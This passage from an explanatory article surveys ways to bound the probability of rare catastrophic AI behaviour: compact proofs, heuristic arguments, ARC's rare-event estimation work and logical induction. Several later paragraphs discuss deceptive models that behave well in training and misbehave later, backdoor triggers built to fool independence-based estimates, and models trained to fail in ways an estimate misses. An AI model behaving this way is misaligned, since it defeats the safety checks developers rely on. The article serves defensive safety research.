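This knowledge removes most of the cases. For example, the team proved that the model must get the list 7, 20, 50, 31 right if it gets certain simpler lists right, such as 7, 7, 50, 31 and 20, 20, 50, 31. Each simpler list has the same largest number and last number as the original, and at most one other number. A computer then has to check only lists of this kind.

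Other shortcuts make the proof even shorter. One groups all numbers well below the largest one and assumes the worst case for them. The team wrote 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two and accuracy averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
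| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the model's internal calculations | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 61.0% |

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fitted the model. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were stronger for models whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of each number.

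The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A model's weights never fit a simple explanation exactly, and a proof must account for the small differences. The team tried simplifying four of the model's tables of weights separately, which left a small error in each. Without an explanation of how these errors interact, the team had to assume that they combine in the worst way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. In a model with more layers, the errors would have more chances to build up.

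Researchers have since extended the method to somewhat harder tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a general way to grade explanations of networks, since a better explanation gives a tighter or shorter proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports useful proofs for small transformers that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and related operations. According to that paper, the main bottleneck for larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people had done by hand. It proposes building the proof from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in several layers with one shared set of features.

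AI provers may remove the bottleneck of writing proofs by hand, given what they did for software in 2026, but the noise would remain. If a network has no short explanation for why its errors stay small, even the best prover can't find a short proof of this kind, because none exists.

### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might study what typically happens instead of the worst case. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each either +1 or −1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 100 or −100. If the signs are independent, like coin tosses, the total will usually be within about 20 of zero. It may be impossible to prove that the signs are independent, but it is a sensible guess until someone finds a reason for them to match.

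*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies this kind of reasoning, which it calls heuristic argument. Its main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians have long conjectured that there are infinitely many. How many should we expect below a million?

There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in this range is prime with probability of about 7.85%. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 0.0785², or about 0.62%. That gives an estimate of 6,162 pairs. (For a general limit *N*, the share of primes is about 1/ln *N*, so the estimate is about *N*/(ln *N*)².)

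We can now look for reasons why the two events are related. If *x* is an odd prime, then *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This doubles the estimate to 12,324. Both numbers avoid being multiples of 3 only when *x* leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. Our estimate used 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 for this probability, so we multiply by 3/4 and get 9,243. The same reasoning for 5 gives 8,665, and including all larger primes gives about 8,136.

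The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is wrong by only 0.4%. But the first correction made the estimate worse, even though the reasoning was valid. Christiano and colleagues accept that this can happen with any method of this kind. So someone who has found one correct argument can't be sure that their estimate has improved.

The estimate can also be completely wrong. For pairs of primes that differ by 1, the first step again predicts thousands of pairs below a million, and infinitely many overall with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounts only for chance, and assumes that nobody has missed a connection like this between the numbers.

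Mathematicians routinely rely on arguments weaker than proof. The belief that the six-state machine Antihydra never halts rests on treating odd and even numbers as if they turned up at random. Christiano and colleagues sampled a list of 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for over 75% of the conjectures.

They want a program that does for heuristic arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. It would take a statement and any number of arguments and return its best guess, or a default guess if it has no arguments. They list six properties the program should have. For example, repeating an argument shouldn't change the answer, and the program should accept anything someone has proved. When they wrote, they knew of no program with all six.

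### Tests on rare outputs

Christiano, Neyman and Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such arguments to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Wu and Hilton, also at ARC, tested an early version of this approach on small language models with one, two and four layers.

They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each, they picked 256 tokens that the model would rarely produce next, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

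Importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the rare token, then correct the estimate for having sampled those inputs more often than they would normally occur. Another method splits the numbers inside the network, just before the output, into two uncorrelated parts and presumes that the parts are independent. It then combines each first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

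Importance sampling gave the better estimates. But it works only if the search finds an input that triggers the behaviour, and Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible. Suppose a network computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output. Yet we can easily estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output bits as random and independent. A search could fail to find a model's secret trigger for the same reason.

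*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the tests and found that the method based on independence tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Uncorrelated quantities can still be related, particularly at their extremes. Importance sampling often found no trigger and returned zero.

Their own method estimates the rare event's probability in stages. An event with a probability of one in a million is about as rare as 20 coin tosses that all come up heads, so a program can estimate its probability by multiplying 20 probabilities of about one half. At each stage, the program keeps the examples that come closest to producing the token and varies them to get new ones. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this was usually more accurate than presuming independence. When underestimates counted much more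 heavily, presuming independence scored better because it tended to overestimate. Most people would prefer a false alarm to a missed catastrophe, but an estimate that is usually too high is not an upper limit, because it can sometimes be too low.

All these tests concern a single token, but the behaviour people worry about, such as carrying out a plan, usually takes many steps. That behaviour must also be defined before anyone can estimate its probability. Wu and Hilton suggest that one could define "the model writes buggy code" by asking another language model whether the code has bugs. This definition is exact enough to allow an estimate, but the result depends on the other model's judgement.

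### Can deduction beat sampling?

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself a more specific goal, which *Competing with sampling* explains with an example. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only if three conditions are true of a model's output, and someone has worked out from the model's structure that the conditions are independent. If each condition is true for one output in a million, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

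ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. Under its "matching sampling principle", each network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the list of its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can in the same time. The algorithm has to reason from the network's structure. If it tried 100 inputs and the output was 1 every time, a statistician would conclude that the output is nearly always 1. ARC's algorithm would count those 100 cases but leave its estimate for all other inputs unchanged until it had an explanation of why the output should be 1 there too. The explanation wouldn't have to be any easier for people to understand than the network itself.

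The first large success concerns untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. A single ReLU unit shows why this can work. If its input follows the standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over a million random inputs will typically be off by about 0.0006.

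In a larger network, the values after the first layer no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The algorithm therefore passes a summary of them from layer to layer. The summary includes averages, correlations between pairs of units, and, for more accuracy, relationships among three or four units at once. A layer with 256 units has about 2.8 million groups of three, so the computation needed to include these relationships grows quickly.

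For networks of this width with two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The most encouraging result was for rare events. The team used the algorithm to estimate how often one of the network's values exceeds 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Even for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the algorithm's estimates were typically off by less than 30%, while sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

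ARC has also found estimates that compete with sampling for several other random problems. One is counting the assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, according to *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. ARC started a public contest to improve the methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Its partner AIcrowd describes developing methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal, and as remarkably hard.

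Trained networks are hard cases because training adjusts the weights together until the network does something useful, which creates dependencies that the presumption of independence leaves out. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one hidden layer in which only the last set of weights had been trained.

In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director describes the plan as two bets. The first, which the director thinks very likely to be right, is that everything a network does has an explanation, as surprising patterns in mathematics and physics usually turn out to have. The second, which the director puts at less than 50–50, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

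*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further difficulty that an explanation of limited length has to leave something out. A deceptive model may perform perfectly in training and misbehave later, when it has the chance, so an explanation of its good performance could omit the deception, which is what developers most need to know about. In 2026 a commenter who had returned to ARC replied that the center now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

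### Logical induction

ARC studies how to estimate particular quantities. Logical induction is a more general theory of how to handle logical uncertainty by assigning probabilities to unproved statements and improving them over time.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the theory with a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a reasoner sets the price of each share to the probability it gives the statement, so 50 cents means 50%. The traders are all the programs that decide what to buy and sell in polynomial time. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time.

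A logical inductor can reach sensible probabilities for distant digits of pi long before it can calculate them. Suppose that every day the market offers a new share in a statement such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7", each about a digit further out, and keeps pricing these shares at 5 cents. About a tenth of them should turn out to be worth $1, so a trader who keeps buying will gain about 5 cents per share, without limit. A logical inductor's prices can't allow unlimited gains like this. Another trader would exploit prices that stay too high, so the prices have to settle near 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits.

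The theory also covers statements that no one can prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only for proofs would only estimate whether a statement has a proof. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that fits basic logic and the proofs found so far. One share in a statement and one in its negation are together worth $1 under every such assignment, so their prices must approach a total of $1 even if neither has a proof.

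Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. For any single trader, the algorithm can find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. It therefore combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets such prices for the supertrader each day. Over time, the price of every provable statement approaches $1 and the price of every refutable statement approaches $0.

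But the theory gives no useful limit on how wrong today's prices can be. Suppose someone set every price in the first million days to 50 cents. Traders could make only a finite profit from those days, so the altered market would still be a logical inductor. A developer who has to decide on day 1,000 whether to release a model would learn nothing from the guarantee.

A cleverer proof can't provide a general deadline either. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for each statement, a day by which its price must be above 50 cents if it is provable and below 50 cents if it is refutable. Checking the price on that day would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic.

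### What more computation buys

All four approaches improve with more computation, but in different ways.

| Approach | What more computation buys | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 100 times as many tests without a failure lower the limit 100-fold | Whether real use resembles the tests |
| Compact proofs | A higher guaranteed accuracy, such as 95% instead of 70% for 16 times the work | Whether a large network has a short enough explanation |
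| Heuristic arguments | An estimate that takes account of more connections | Whether an important connection is still missing |
| Logical induction | Prices that withstand more traders | How far today's prices are from the truth |

Wu and colleagues' theorem gives a precise comparison between their algorithm and testing for wide random networks. With either method, halving the typical error takes four times as much computation. For the same error, their algorithm needs less computation than testing, by a factor proportional to the network's width. It would therefore be most valuable for the largest networks, if anyone can extend it to trained ones.

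Only compact proofs give a guarantee without a statistical or unproved assumption, and so far they work only for tiny models. An obvious objection to the other methods is that an estimate that can be wrong is no guarantee. In ARC's example of three conditions, suppose that a single secret phrase makes all three true and accounts for nearly every time any of them is true. The real probability of an alarm is then about one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Someone who plants a backdoor would choose this kind of hidden connection.

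Defenders can reply that developers have no proofs about large language models and release them on the basis of tests. A test result also depends on the unproved assumption that people will use the model much as the testers did. An estimate based on the network's structure might at least reveal a danger that no test would trigger. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, even if none occurs during training.

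This is a good reason to want such estimates as well as tests, but the estimates aren't safe to rely on alone. Training a model to lower an estimate could also teach it to fail in ways that the estimate misses. ARC hopes to prevent this by building the explanation during training, so that it records each connection as training creates it. ARC thinks this might take about as much computation as the training itself. Its director puts the chance of finding such an explanation for a large model at less than 50–50.

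It is also hard to find out how often the estimates are wrong. Wu and Hilton could check theirs because they had run the models 4.3 billion times, but a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that many runs. Nobody can check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ this way. Confidence in it would have to come from the method's success with more common events or from a theorem about the method. The theorem that Wu and colleagues proved covers only networks with random weights.
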